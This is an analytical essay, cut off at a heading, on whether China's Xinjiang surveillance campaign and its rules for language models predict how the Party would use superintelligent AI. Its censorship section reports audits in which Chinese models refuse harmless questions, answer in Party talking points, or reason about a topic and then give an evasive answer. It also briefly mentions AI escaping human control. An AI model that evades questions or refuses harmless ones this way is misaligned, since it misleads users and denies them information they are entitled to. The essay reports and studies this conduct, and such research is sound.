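# Does China's digital repression predict how it would use superintelligent AI?

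## What do people predict from China's repression, and why?

Digital repression is the use of surveillance, censorship and data systems to deter, find or punish opposition. China's government practises it on a vast scale. Some writers and officials argue from this that the government would use superintelligent AI to make its rule permanent and perhaps to extend it over other countries, and that democracies should therefore develop such AI first. The argument is relevant to current decisions, such as whether American firms may sell advanced chips to China and how far American AI developers can slow down for safety.

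When people predict what "China" would do with AI, they nearly always mean what the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party (the CCP, or the Party) would do. The Party has ruled China since 1949. It controls the ministries, courts, police and army, and lets no rival compete for power. Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. In 2018 the legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit, so no term limit now requires him to step down.

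Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, writes instead about "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thinks it could be one or two years away, or a good deal further. Powerful AI is a somewhat lower bar than superintelligence, but both raise the same political worry that whoever owns such a system could use software to do much of what a state now needs officials, engineers and soldiers to do.

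The idea of a race for this technology is older than today's systems. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Transformer's writer thinks the race story serves the companies that tell it and may misread China's aims for AI, but grants that some who tell it are sincere. Race proponents, the writers and officials who argue that democracies must reach superintelligence before China does, are a mixed group, and their motives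 do not determine whether their forecast is right.

### The argument as race proponents make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the most influential versions of the case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. In the central passage he writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", then lists reminders of what kind of regime it is. He says the Party still venerates Mao Zedong, whose rule killed tens of millions, and that it recently put a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of the Xinjiang region, into camps and crushed a free Hong Kong. By his account, it tracks phones, keeps DNA databases, runs facial recognition and recruits citizens to report on their neighbours. Censors screen text messages, and police bring in families at home when a child overseas attends a protest. He also calls Xi dictator for life, and says the Party talks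 of taking a free neighbour, meaning Taiwan, by force and wants a world order with China at the centre.

Aschenbrenner calls his list a "reminder" but leaves the reader to work out what it implies about how the Party would use superintelligence. Most of the items concern people inside China. He allows that the Party might behave responsibly towards other countries once it had superintelligence, and replies only that the history of dictators of that sort "is not pretty". That reply relies on the history of other dictators, which is a different kind of evidence from China's own record.

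Aschenbrenner also makes an argument that doesn't depend on China's record. He writes that superintelligence would let its holder crush opposition and lock in a plan for humanity, and that anyone would find this temptation hard to resist. This would apply to the US government as well as China's. He hopes the American constitutional tradition would hold the temptation in check, which is a claim about institutions that doesn't rely on evidence from Xinjiang.

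Amodei is more explicit about his criteria. He worries about whoever has the most access to AI, starts with the most political power, or has a history of repression. He is most concerned about the Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and AI companies, including his own. He ranks the Party first because it combines AI ability second only to America's, an autocratic government, and a high-tech surveillance state that it has already used against the Uyghurs. He thinks it has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism, and that this may be the default outcome within China.

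Repression is only one factor in that ranking. Amodei observes that North Korea is more repressive than China, but he fears it less because it has no significant AI industry. He ranks democracies second, though they have no comparable record of repression, because AI tools need so few people to run them that a government might evade the safeguards that normally stop it from using its army and spies against its own people. He also says early in the essay that nothing in it should convey "certainty or even likelihood". His argument is therefore closer to a ranking of dangers than a forecast of what the Party will do, although readers often take it as a forecast.

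US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He also indicated that America's large defence budget would fail to protect the country. The reported remarks concern the balance of power between two states and don't mention surveillance or censorship. Someone could hold the same fear about a rival that treated its own citizens well.

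Anthropic has presented the policy that follows from this argument to Congress. Testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Party close the gap. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic gave the general principle that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A good deal of the recent literature for this argument therefore comes from one company, which competes with Chinese developers.

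In September, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His position on China had changed mainly in the remedy he proposed. In his January essay he was sceptical of nearly all international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. In September he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of such coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

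Amodei still opposes a Chinese lead in AI and wants to keep the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The newsletter writer Stefan Bauschard quotes his reasons, given in September, in *The Race to What?* (2026). Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that projects associated with the Party would run alignment risks, meaning that an AI system might pursue ends its makers did not intend, and that American companies are working to prevent this. Even if those projects avoided such risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Neither reason draws on the surveillance state that helped put the Party at the top of the January ranking. Amodei already feared conquest in January,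 and the September passage adds the worry about alignment.

Bauschard is unpersuaded by the argument that China could dominate democracies because it is authoritarian and might lead in AI. He calls this an "incomplete link chain", a term from competitive debating, because its proponents explain too little about how each step leads to the next.

Beijing rejects such predictions. A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering", WYSO reported, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. But the Party's security officials have similar fears about American AI. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that hostile forces were using AI to wage a propaganda war on China and directly threatening its political and ideological security. He named American models, including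 Anthropic's Claude, as weapons.

### Three predictions

Race proponents tend to mix several predictions together. The domestic one is that the Party would use superintelligence to tighten its control over people in China. Aschenbrenner imagines AI systems with near-perfect lie detection assessing every citizen for dissent. Amodei imagines a government that reads all electronic communications and lists everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so openly.

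The permanence prediction is that superintelligence would lead to entrenchment, meaning that no revolt, coup, division within the elite or outside pressure could remove the Party from power. No past dictatorship was permanent, as Aschenbrenner says, but past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might change sides, which a robotic force programmed for perfect obedience would never do. Amodei makes a related point about autocrats' continuing need for people to carry out their orders.

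The external prediction is that the Party would use superintelligence to control other countries. Aschenbrenner argues for the military half by analogy with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology twenty or thirty years ahead beat the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and Iraq 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI researchers would compress decades of weapons development into that time, and that it might even allow a first strike that destroyed a rival's nuclear forces. His argument is about what a leading state could do, not whether the Party would want to do it.

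Cameras and censors in Chinese cities are fairly direct evidence for the domestic prediction, that the state would continue its current repression with better tools. They are much weaker evidence for the permanence prediction. Most autocrats would like to stay in office indefinitely but have lacked the means, so this prediction depends largely on what the technology could do and whether the leadership stayed united. It is also unclear who would be entrenched. The robotic army Aschenbrenner describes answers to "a single political leader", so it would protect Xi or his successor from his own colleagues as well as from the public. The leader could become irremovable while the Party withered as an institution.

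The external prediction could fail while the other two come true, or the reverse. Amodei describes a world split into rival spheres, where several powers have their own AI and none can overpower the rest, but each represses its own population and is very hard to overthrow. In that world, the domestic and permanence predictions come true for China and the external one fails. Bessent's fear could come true under a Chinese government that had relaxed its controls at home.

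The distinction also matters for policy. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression, but a lead for democracies mainly protects democracies. He hopes that a democratic coalition with the best AI could also contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own citizens, but this needs a separate argument, since the Party could keep using whatever AI it already had.

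### From record to forecast

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei sets out the inference step by step, which makes it hard for a critic to say where exactly the disagreement lies. Assuming that the record is accurate, the argument appears to need three premises:

1. The Party's repression reveals a lasting motive, and is more than a response to the troubles of a particular moment.
2. That motive would survive a large change in the Party's circumstances, and a change of leaders.
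3. The technology would deliver what race proponents fear, and would deliver it to the Party.

The record of repression is used as evidence for premise 1. Observers can document what a government did far more easily than why, and several motives can produce the same act. The motive also has to fit the prediction. A settled wish to silence critics in China would support the domestic prediction, but the external prediction requires a motive that concerns foreigners, and there could be plenty of evidence for the first motive and very little for the second.

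Premise 2 is harder to support than it looks, because superintelligence would itself change the circumstances. Everything on Aschenbrenner's list comes from a Party that depends on millions of officials, police officers and workers and could in principle lose power. The forecast is about a Party that would no longer need most of those people and perhaps could not lose power. Whether the leaders would be the same depends largely on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives within a year or two, the first leaders to control it will probably be those in charge now, and their record is at least the relevant one. If it takes twenty years, the forecast is about politicians nobody can yet name. The prediction of permanent rule has to cover later leaders in either case, because that rule would outlast the leaders who began it.

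Premise 3 is about engineering as much as politics. It requires surveillance that can detect loyalty, machines that can replace soldiers, a lead large enough to matter against countries with their own AI, and AI that obeys. Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI may escape human control, then treating the same systems as obedient once China has them. This is not quite fair, because the passage Bauschard quotes allows for both possibilities. Still, if a Chinese project lost control of its AI, the Party would not gain permanent rule over anyone, though the result might be a catastrophe.

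Race proponents can reply that, with so much at stake, the premises need only be plausible. Aschenbrenner writes that if America and its allies lose the race "we risk it all", and Amodei reasons similarly when he declines to rely on nuclear deterrence against a state with powerful AI. This reasoning may justify precautions against an unlikely event, but it does not make the event more likely, so anyone predicting what the Party would do still has to examine the premises.

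Premise 1 in particular depends on why the Party represses, and the Party's acts alone fit two explanations. The insecurity explanation is that the Party represses because it fears losing power, so repression follows the threats its leaders perceive. If so, a Party that superintelligence had made safe might have less reason to repress. The appetite explanation is that the Party wants control for its own sake and takes as much as it can. In that case, better tools would lead to more control even if the Party already felt safe.

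## How does surveillance in Xinjiang work, and what does it show?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both cite the treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest. It is the strongest evidence in the argument from China's record. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live there. Starting in 2017, officials locked up about a million of them without trial, with help from a computer system that picked out suspects.

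Race proponents tend to treat the Xinjiang campaign as a preview of what the Party would do with far better AI. How well it predicts that depends partly on how much of the work software did. If computers mostly ran the campaign, Xinjiang is a small version of the AI-run control that Amodei describes. But the campaign may have been run mostly by police and officials, in which case it relied on people whom superintelligence would supposedly make unnecessary.

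The campaign followed deadly violence. In 2009 Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). Xi launched a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism in 2014, and in August 2016 the Party put Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet, in charge of Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) dates the sharp escalation to Chen's appointment.

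### From checkpoint to camp

Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from a police app. In early 2018 the campaign group Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that officials in Xinjiang used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, the region's central policing database. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app, and Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*. The code showed in detail what officials entered and what alerts they received. The researchers had no password and never connected to the IJOP's servers, so they learned much less about what the central system did in between.

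Some of the data came from machines. Cameras, some with facial recognition, covered public places, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, people walked through "data doors" that secretly logged their phones' identifying codes. Petrol stations scanned number plates and made drivers swipe identity cards. The IJOP also drew on records of electricity use and parcel deliveries.

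Officials gathered the rest by hand. They searched phones in the street and visited homes to ask whether the family had relatives abroad or owned exercise equipment. The app had fields for height, blood type, car colour and political affiliation. Separately, the authorities took DNA samples, fingerprints and iris scans from residents aged 12 to 65.

The IJOP linked this information to each person's national identity number. Much of the system appeared to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, the system alerted an officer to find out why. Other triggers included unusual electricity use, a phone that had gone "off-grid", a long stay abroad, and a relative with a new phone number. Officers also checked for 51 internet tools considered suspicious, including WhatsApp and Viber. Some of the listed behaviour was religious, such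 as preaching the Quran without permission, but Human Rights Watch found that most of it had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity.

A flag reached a local officer as an "investigative mission", with the person's details and a form to fill in. For unusual electricity use, the officer could choose an explanation from a menu, such as renovation or new appliances, or record that there was none. The officer then decided whether the police should investigate in depth. When a listed person passed through a checkpoint, the alert could carry an order to collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

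In the villages, the next step was usually a meeting. *The Karakax List* (Zenz, 2020) reconstructs the routine from local government files. (Adrian Zenz is a German anthropologist at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation in Washington, and Beijing has sanctioned him.) Teams of visiting officials spent the day in people's homes and met each evening to discuss whom they found suspicious. Several teams reported sending people to camps as a result. The teams typed their findings into the app, and the IJOP sent them to investigate whatever its rules had flagged. Some of the system's apparent findings must therefore have started as notes by officials.

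The case of a woman whom researchers call Ms. T shows most of the sequence. She is on the Aksu List, a leaked record of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture, which Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) outlined publicly. TRT World's *HRW* reported that the list gives "links with sensitive countries" as the reason for her detention and records calls from a foreign number. The number belonged to her sister, who told researchers that police had interrogated Ms. T around the date on the list and had asked specifically about her relative overseas.

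The sister has had no direct contact with the family since. She heard through an intermediary that Ms. T was working in a factory and could go home only at weekends, according to the Human Rights Watch text that IFEX, a free-expression network, republished. She believes the work is forced because Ms. T had been training for a different career. The police record documents the flag and the detention, but the account of the factory comes from the sister.

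People could still be flagged after their release from detention. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim could move freely for a week after he left a police detention centre, but then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. An officer told him that the police updated the list every day, and agreed that he should stay at home.

### What the leaked files add

ICIJ published the China Cables in November 2019. They include a camp manual and four short bulletins about the IJOP, all from 2017 and marked secret, as well as a court document. James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that they matched every template he had seen. The manual, approved by Xinjiang's top security official, Zhu Hailun, required staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes, score detainees on their "ideological transformation" and keep them for at least a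 year.

The bulletins give the best figures for what happened after the IJOP flagged someone. In one week of June 2017, it produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports that officials sent 15,683 of them to camps, placed 706 in criminal detention and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". Officials locked up about two thirds of the people on the list within days and apparently meant to lock up most of the rest. In that week, at least, human review of the computer's list protected very few people.

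Another bulletin was about Zapya, an app for sharing files between phones without an internet connection. Security officials counted almost 1.9 million Uyghur users in Xinjiang and identified 32 who had joined terrorist organisations, about one in 58,000. Local officials received orders to screen all of them.

The Karakax List, which leaked in 2019, is a 137-page table from a single county. It covers 311 people who had been in camps and had relatives overseas, with details of their families, neighbours and religious habits. Zenz found 484 people in the document whom officials had sent for "re-education", and he sorted the stated reasons. The most common was a breach of birth-control rules, often alongside another reason, followed in order by being "untrustworthy", religion and links abroad. For 88 people, "untrustworthy" was in effect the only reason. Officials commonly paired the word with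 a decade of birth, as in an untrustworthy person born in the 1990s. One person had applied for a passport but never left China, and according to the file there was nothing unusual about them.

Very few of these people appear to have been militants. Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur activist in Norway who checked names and details in the Karakax List, found only three cases related to separatism, according to The China Project's *New leaks show how China targeted Muslims for internment*. TRT World reported that officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason in only about a tenth of cases on the Aksu List.

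The Karakax List has no stamps or signatures, so Zenz had to authenticate it from its contents. He matched 337 identities to real people through other government files and a database from a Chinese facial-recognition company. This rules out a forger who made up identity numbers, but not one who had genuine records. Zenz also points out that the list and the China Cables use the same names for the camps' three security zones, though this would be stronger support if the two leaks had come from different sources. Satellite images are a better check, and he found three of the four named camps on them. Human Rights Watch had the police app more than a year before the list surfaced, and officers using it had to look for many of the same things that appear in the list.

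A third leak, the Xinjiang Police Files, came from police computers in two counties, and news organisations published it in May 2022. It contains thousands of photographs of detainees and other residents, along with police spreadsheets and internal speeches. Reporters examined the photographs' embedded data and matched some of the people to relatives abroad. The files are also the best evidence of the top leadership's responsibility. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) analyses a speech from June 2018 in which the minister, Zhao Kezhi, describes Xi's support for the campaign and for further spending on detention facilities and staff. The speech makes it unlikely that local officials acted without Xi's knowledge.

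### How many people, and what Beijing says

Nobody outside the government has a full count of the detainees. The usual estimate is a million, and the evidence for it is indirect. ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* notes that a UN committee heard credible reports of that number. Zenz identified 78 bids by contractors to build or expand camps, including one camp of nearly 900,000 square feet, according to ChinaFile's *'Reeducating' Xinjiang's Muslims*. The bids show roughly how much space the authorities wanted, but not how many people they detained. ChinaFile thinks Zhao's speech makes earlier estimates of one to two million more plausible.

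The leaked lists are poor samples for estimating the total number of detainees. In the Karakax List, 656 of 2,802 adults, or 23 per cent, had been in a camp, detention centre or prison at some point. But the 311 main entries are on the list because officials interned them. Without them the share falls to about 14 per cent, and that is probably still too high for the whole county, since most of the remaining people are relatives or neighbours of detainees. The usual estimate of a million detainees would be about 8 per cent of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims, children included, so the list is at least compatible with it.

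The UN human rights office published an assessment in August 2022. According to the summary in CCP Deconstructed's *Xinjiang IJOP Risk Lists and the Detention Chain*, the office found serious violations that may constitute crimes against humanity and recorded China's position that the measures were counterterrorism and vocational education. The office said "may" partly because it is not a court. Human Rights Watch says outright that the abuses amount to crimes against humanity.

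Beijing kept the camps secret at first. In October 2018 Xinjiang's governor acknowledged what he called "professional vocational training institutions". A year later the Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news" and told reporters the centres fully guaranteed trainees' personal freedom. It also claimed Xinjiang had suffered thousands of terrorist incidents between the 1990s and 2016 and none in the three years since.

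Double-locked doors and a one-year minimum stay are hard to reconcile with personal freedom. The claim about terrorism deserves more attention because the attacks were real, though the government's control of information makes its figures impossible to check. Very few of the stated reasons for detention involve violence, but that does not make counterterrorism a mere pretext. New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang* quotes Chen's aim of catching terrorists "before they appear". Political scientists call this preventive repression, which means acting against people before they have done anything, because the state judges them likely to become a threat. A detainee can't refute that judgement by pointing out that he is innocent, because nobody has accused him of a completed act.

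### How much did software do?

Mulvenon described the IJOP to ICIJ as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement. Human Rights Watch thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities advertised. Neither had seen the central system, which may have included analysis that left no trace in the app. But researchers did examine the app's code, and most of what they found was rules that a programmer could have written decades ago.

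The campaign also took a lot of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch households, or about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. From October 2016 a second programme required officials to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. Zenz found that a February 2017 order in Hotan prefecture, which includes Karakax, made each official, village police officer and team member responsible for 40 households. Households also had to supervise and report on one another in groups of ten. In his first months, Chen also recruited large numbers of police and built thousands of police stations and checkpoints, probably to prevent unrest once the internments began.

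All this was expensive and error-prone. Karakax county issued 187 million yuan of bonds in 2016 and 2.48 billion yuan in 2018. Eight of the 25 projects it was financing in 2018 were related to camps. Staff entered much of the data by hand, and 29 of the 1,815 identity numbers in the Karakax List have the wrong number of digits. One official complained that his colleagues' eyes were red from keeping up with the work the IJOP required, and in 2019 Human Rights Watch was unsure how long the authorities could sustain the effort.

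It is unclear from the sources how much the IJOP, rather than officials, determined who was detained. In the June 2017 bulletin, the IJOP supplied more than 24,000 names in a week, but in the Karakax List, an IJOP notification is only the sixth most common of eight kinds of reason for internment. The sources differ partly because the bulletin counts only people the IJOP had flagged, not those officials picked themselves. The June week also fell during the peak period for internments. In one village of 154 households, the number of people in "education and training" rose from 6 to 21 during 2017, and the local team attributed the increase to both notifications from above and its own investigations.

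On this evidence, the campaign in Xinjiang was labour-intensive, but it also depended on digital tools. No number of officials could have searched the records of nearly two million Zapya users by hand, or spotted one man entering a mall. Human Rights Watch compares the resulting control over movement to that of the Mao era, except that the police could now vary restrictions from person to person while still allowing the movement of labour that the economy needed.

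Software also helped superiors control officials. The app logged officers' locations when they filed information and scored them on how well they completed their tasks, and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal. Even so, Wang Yongzhi, the Party secretary of Yarkand county, released thousands of detainees, according to Zenz. The permanence prediction assumes that machines would remove this kind of disobedience. In Xinjiang, the Party used software to pursue that goal but still needed hundreds of thousands of people, some of whom disobeyed.

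### After the camps

The mass internment wound down from 2019. In Karakax, about three quarters of the 311 main cases ended with a decision to release, in some cases into supervised jobs in industrial parks, and three camps had their watchtowers and razor wire removed in the first half of 2019. Human Rights Watch wrote in August 2026 that some camps appear to have closed, but that available official figures suggest prisons still hold several hundred thousand of the region's Turkic Muslims. It also cites a May 2026 Financial Times analysis, which found that Xinjiang appears to have the world's highest prison capacity relative to population.

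Grose, in *The Patient Labor of Assimilation*, argues that long prison sentences have replaced short internment, and that much of the assimilation now happens through labour programmes and boarding schools. Formal imprisonment requires a court sentence, but this offers little protection. One man in the China Cables was sentenced to ten years after urging co-workers to pray, avoid pornography and not mix with people who didn't pray.

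Short detentions also continued. *Xinjiang's repression of Uyghurs has evolved, not ended* (Zenz, 2026) reports, based on an insider's testimony, that local authorities received quotas for them in early 2023. Officials filled the quotas by searching residents' past conduct for minor infractions, such as missing a state ceremony or owning fitness equipment. The method resembles the one used in 2017 and seems to have depended on local officials just as much.

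The basic designs of Xinjiang's surveillance systems resemble those that police were planning or using across China in 2019, Human Rights Watch found, though Xinjiang had gone furthest. Dividing neighbourhoods into grids to watch them more closely was first tried in Beijing in 2004, and Chen brought street-corner police stations from Tibet, where he had earlier sent 100,000 officials to live in villages. Large companies have also taken an interest in police equipment for recognising Uyghurs. In 2020 the research firm IPVM found a Huawei report in which facial-recognition software passed a test for "Uighur alerts", according to TRT World.

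The authorities have kept buying digital tools for other regions. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by Mishel Kondi of the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, who used more than 300,000 procurement records to examine digital surveillance in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Procurement records are good evidence of what security agencies want but weaker evidence of how well the equipment works. Mass internment on Xinjiang's scale has not followed in the other three regions.

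### Willingness, ability and motive

The Party's leaders were clearly willing to carry out mass repression. They approved the detention of a very large number of people who had committed no crime, and kept up the repression after foreign governments imposed sanctions. It is less clear that they would treat the Han majority the same way, because much of the campaign targeted Islam and Uyghur identity, which the Party regards with particular suspicion. But the IJOP appears to have collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, and rules about petrol and electricity would work equally well on anyone.

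The state could monitor a whole region and detain perhaps a tenth of its Turkic Muslim adults, but it needed a huge workforce to do so, and its grounds for suspicion were crude. Officials interned people because their "thinking is hard to grasp", which suggests the system was far from the AI that Aschenbrenner imagines detecting private dissent. Better AI would remove some of these limits, so the record supports the domestic prediction fairly well. It is little help in judging to what extent a government could manage without loyal staff.

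The motive is harder to infer, even from the scale of the campaign. *Innovating Repression*, a later work by Zenz, found that pressure to "round up all who should be rounded up" led officials to detain far more people than planned. He attributes this to political paranoia and compares it to the over-enforcement of China's zero-Covid rules. If he is right, the number of detainees partly reflects local officials' fear of their superiors and overstates what the leadership set out to do.

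The persistence of the repression doesn't settle the matter either. Human Rights Watch's *China's 'Beautiful Xinjiang' Continues to Oppress Uyghurs* (2023) recounts that Xi claimed "hard-won social stability" for Xinjiang in August 2023. That same year, local officials were working to detention quotas. The controls outlasted the attacks that supposedly justified them, which fits the appetite explanation. But a leadership that still feared unrest and believed its controls had produced the calm would also have kept them.

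## What must Chinese language models censor, and what does that reveal?

Xinjiang's surveillance system predates chatbots built on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text how to answer questions and write. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the best known of these chatbots, in November 2022. China began blocking it in February 2023 and issued rules that summer on what Chinese models may generate. These rules are more relevant than anything in Xinjiang to forecasting how China would use superintelligent AI, because they show how the Party reacted to a new and powerful kind of AI.

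### What the rules require

The main rules on what Chinese language models must censor are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the Measures as an extension of China's existing censorship, though the Measures share some aims with AI laws elsewhere, such as encouraging innovation and protecting privacy. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism or undermines social stability. These bans clearly cover calls for revolution, but they could also cover much ordinary criticism, since almost any unflattering fact might harm the nation's image.

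The state leaves the censoring itself to companies, which must make sure their training data is lawful, screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use those services. Providers completed this process for 238 services in 2024.

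A technical standard requires developers to test their models against the forbidden categories. They need banks of test questions and must show that a model refuses enough of the questions it should refuse without refusing too many it should answer. So, at least on paper, a company can't comply by building a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Separate rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026.

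The regulator also checks what companies do. According to a Carnegie Endowment report cited by Pan and Xu, specialised teams audited models for "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions. From April to July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. It reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic material. The regulator has reason to exaggerate its successes, but there is little reason to doubt that it wanted companies to make these changes.

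### Where the censorship enters

Some of the censorship in Chinese language models comes from the training data, before a developer makes any decision. Chinese censors have deleted posts about protests and similar events for many years, so training text from the Chinese internet contains little about them and a lot of state media.

Developers then train the model further to behave as they want, which includes teaching it what to refuse. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) put 32 sensitive questions in English to GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It answered all of them in detail, including provocative ones about the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. When he asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Missing data can't easily explain these refusals, because the model evidently had the information.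 A filter on Zhipu's servers can't have been responsible either, because Frank ran his own copy of the model. The later training is therefore the most likely cause.

Companies can also put filters around the finished service. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, sometimes returns the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot suggested changing the topic when asked certain questions, then erased the conversation. In manual tests, they also found censorship at the user-account level.

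### What Chinese models refuse, and how they answer

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked nearly all the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were arguably worse than refusals. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel peace laureate China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. But the gap in accuracy was smaller than the gap in refusals. Between 8 and 22 per cent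 of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the GPT models, and some of those errors may be due to ignorance.

These differences could have causes other than regulation, such as weaker technology or different training data. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that people in China can discuss within limits. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain most of the gap on the sensitive ones. Models also refused more often in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with Chinese training data being part of the cause, but language mattered much less than the model's country of origin.

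ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the Measures took effect. This fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but it is a single model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. They don't claim to have proved that regulation is the cause. Regulation is still probably the main cause, because the regulator has publicly described making companies block this kind of content.

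The refusal rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter censorship, because Pan and Xu chose mostly questions on which the government suppresses information. But models can also refuse harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's final answers with the reasoning it writes out first. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material censored in China. R1 returned an error or a blank for only 12. For another 72, about 11 per cent, it used key terms from the topic in its reasoning but gave a final answer about something else, with none of those terms.

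Neither happened with 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if R1 dropped 11 per cent of all topics, it would drop none in a set of 20 about one time in ten. Counting keywords is also a rough way to measure relevance. Still, the examples that Qiu and colleagues print are plainly evasions.

DeepSeek looks far more open in this audit than in Pan and Xu's. Qiu and colleagues found under 2 per cent of topics blocked, while Pan and Xu reported a 36 per cent refusal rate. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Pan and Xu counted an apology or a statement that the model could not answer as a refusal, whereas Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks. The questions also differed.

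A model can also answer a question in the Party's terms, which a count of refusals doesn't measure. Frank put 16 sensitive questions in Chinese to nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another AI system scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure Party talking points). In Alibaba's Qwen family, a model from September 2024 refused one question and averaged 4.3 on the rest. Its successor from April 2025 refused four and averaged 4.8. Two models from February 2026 refused none, so they would look the freest by refusals alone, but they scored 5. On parallel questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University in Ohio, the models scored close to 1.

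The trend is weak evidence because it comes from four models by one company. No person checked the top scores, and Frank found that in a related task the same AI judge flagged 43 answers as evasive, while a human rater flagged 14. Human reviewers read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models. They found Party propaganda in 94 per cent of the answers from an older Qwen model and 78 per cent of those from a small DeepSeek model, but in none from Zhipu's GLM-4, which was accurate 88 per cent of the time. Companies under the same rules evidently produce quite different models.

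### Criticism and organising

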